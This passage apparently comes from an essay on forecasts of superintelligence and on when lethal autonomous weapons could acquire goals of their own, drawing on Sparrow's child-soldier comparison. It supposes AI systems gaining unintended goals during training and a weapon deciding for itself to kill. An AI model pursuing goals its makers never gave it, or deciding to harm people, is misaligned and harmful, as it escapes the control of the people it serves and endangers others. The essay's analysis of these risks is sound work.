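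Some forecasts now give dates much earlier than the end of the century. The AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human experts, was mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their own results into the model, the date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, since it assumes that what they measured on single chips holds for research at the largest companies.

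These dates are about when AI will do work that people want done. An AI system could outperform every expert at that work while pursuing only the goals people gave it. Armies also have little reason to want a weapon with its own goals. They want weapons that find targets despite jamming, and one that might question the war would be a liability. If machines do acquire their own goals, it will more likely be by accident during training than because a general ordered it, and nobody can predict when such an accident would happen.

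Even a system with such aims would have to be built into a weapon. Engineers would need to fit it onto an affordable computer, commanders would need to trust it, and its maker might refuse to supply it. Each of these obstacles could delay such a weapon until years after superintelligence arrives.

The third scenario could also come first. Sparrow modelled it on a child soldier, who can decide to kill without being an expert at anything. He remarked in 2010 that killing someone is much easier for a robot than helping them. Children have some grasp of what death is, and things that matter to them, long before they could design an experiment. If a drone lacks things like these, then forecasts of superintelligence are the wrong guide to when one could decide to kill.
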